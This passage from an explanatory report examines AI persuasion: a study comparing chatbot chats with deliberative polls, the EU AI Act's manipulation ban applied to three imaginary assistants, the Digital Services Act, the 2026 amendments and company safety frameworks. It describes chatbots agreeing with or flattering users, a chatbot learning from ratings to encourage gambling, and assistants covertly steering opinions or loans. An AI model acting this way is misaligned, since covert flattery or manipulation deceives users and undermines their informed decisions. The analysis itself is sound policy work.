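However, the chatbot conversations did not narrow the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, which had shrunk by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the deliberative polls. Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots agree with users more readily than other citizens do, but they did not test this.

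The correlation is evidence that when people openly discuss policy with these models, the resulting changes are not arbitrary. It doesn't show that any particular change is an improvement. It also doesn't measure the overall size of the changes, so a model that moved people three times as far as deliberation did could have an equally high correlation. The correlation could also be high for a model with a strong lean on two or three proposals if it agreed with deliberation on the other 60 or so.

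A chatbot might also move people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation would, but do it by flattering them or giving only one side's facts. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causes may differ, and that deliberative polls are not perfectly neutral because somebody has to select the briefing material. A model could also do better than a poll, so they recommend investigating large differences case by case instead of training models to match the polls.

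The comparison also provides little evidence about subtle influence, because these participants knew which issue they were discussing. Someone who wants help with a post has not agreed to reconsider their opinion. They might object to a hidden influence on it even if they would have reached the same opinion after a week of deliberation.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most direct legal ban on manipulation by AI. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if several other conditions also hold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system is banned under this provision only if it meets all of these conditions.

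The table applies them to three imaginary systems. The entries are judgements about the wording, and a court could disagree.

| Condition | Assistant told to steer users into a ruinous loan | Assistant told to slip in arguments about a policy | Editing tool with an unintended lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells the system or someone uses it | Met | Met | Met |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met | Possibly met, since it hides its aim | Doubtful |
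| It materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide differently as a result | Probably met | Doubtful if the arguments are true and brief | Doubtful |
| It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Met if the losses are large | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The word "subliminal" does not describe tilted text well. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's introductory explanation, describes subliminal components as sounds, images or video that people cannot perceive. Users can read every word of a tilted summary, even if they don't notice its effect.

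Despite the word "purposefully" in the ban, the European Commission's draft guidelines did not require a human intention to deceive, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It was enough that the system used manipulative techniques. The ban could therefore cover behavior that a model's makers don't know about, such as a chatbot learning from users' ratings to encourage gambling, as happened in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. A general preference for cheerful or liberal wording is harder to describe as a manipulative technique.

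The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the cases in this field. The recital mentions harm to "physical, psychological health or financial interests" in particular, which leaves room for other harms, but a slight change in someone's opinion about a basic income is not much like these examples. The article also covers harm to "another person or group of persons", so the victims need not be users, and both individual and collective harm, in Smuha's terms, are included. It does not mention harm to elections or to society as a whole. A lawyer who relied on it after AI manipulation swayed a referendum would have to identify people who had suffered significant harm.

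### Duties to look for wider risks

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to Smuha's idea of societal harm. It applies extra rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As Tsirtsis and colleagues explain, these companies must investigate and reduce *systemic risks*, including negative effects on civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression. They must also undergo independent audits. These duties apply without proof of a loss to any particular user.

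Tsirtsis and colleagues nevertheless doubt that judges would treat an AI's slanted edits as a systemic risk, because the edits are neither false nor a clear violation of human rights. That seems too narrow a reading of the law, since a true but one-sided text can have a negative effect on an election. Their stronger reason is that no one has yet shown that such edits change opinion or votes on a real platform. The law also covers a chatbot only if it is part of a large platform or search engine, or counts as one itself, so Grok's explanations on X are more easily covered than a separate writing app.

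The AI Act has separate rules on systemic risk for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers have to test their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a biased edit would probably not qualify as a systemic risk either, because the Act's examples concern illegal, false or discriminatory content.

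A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties, weakens that argument. Signatories must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, weapons of mass destruction and "harmful manipulation". The code defines the last as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and specifically mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect. This is close to a population-level test, but "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a deliberate campaign, so the definition fits a covert political chatbot better than one that leans to one side by accident. The code also applies to model developers, not to every company that adds its own instructions to somebody else's model.

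### Is there a gap in the law?

The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* presents the legal analysis by Tsirtsis and colleagues as showing a gap in regulation. Tsirtsis and colleagues are more cautious in places. They write that introducing bias into users' posts is "still legal", but that the AI Act could apply if researchers showed that the design of these tools influences voting.

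The analysis does not discuss two important rules, the ban on manipulation in Article 5 and the code's category of harmful manipulation. It also describes the AI Act as "not yet in force", although the ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

The EU has since amended the Act. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did little to change the position on subtle influence:

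- **Manipulation and general-purpose models.** The existing bans and the rules for general-purpose models remain generally unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).
- **A new ban.** The Act now also prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that this ban took effect on 2 December 2026.
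- **High-risk systems.** The rules for most of these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, as Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

The delay matters because the high-risk category includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. Their developers won't have to manage risks, test for bias or allow human oversight until a year from now. Even then, the rules won't cover a general writing tool that sways voters by accident, because coverage depends on what a system is intended to do.

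The Act's disclosure rules already apply, but they do not fill the gap. Companies and others who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rules would therefore not cover most ordinary posts that people polish with AI. Readers of a labeled post would also learn only that AI helped, not which view it favored.

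The claim of a gap is therefore largely right about unintended bias in a tool that edits or explains posts. It is too broad for deliberate covert persuasion, because the ban could cover that if the harm were significant, and the code tells developers to assess it. Enforcement is also weak. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform has withdrawn from a commitment to help fund an independent body that would give researchers access to data.

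### Company safety frameworks

AI companies also write their own rules about which capabilities are too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion in 2025.

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o as medium risk in that category. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the tracked categories, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, which concern severe harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse.

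In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would likely cause severe harm on a large scale. The framework treats manipulation as a possible catastrophe in its own right, whereas OpenAI's revision left it to ordinary product policy.

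In practice, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks differ less on subtle influence than they appear to. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns misuse and substantial changes, so a model that shifted the opinions of a billion people by 0.02 SD without anyone intending it would probably not reach it. OpenAI's separate test for political bias is more relevant to such a model because it doesn't depend on misuse, but it measures bias in the text rather than the text's effect on readers. Neither framework, as revised in 2025, limits how far a model may shift its users' average opinion.
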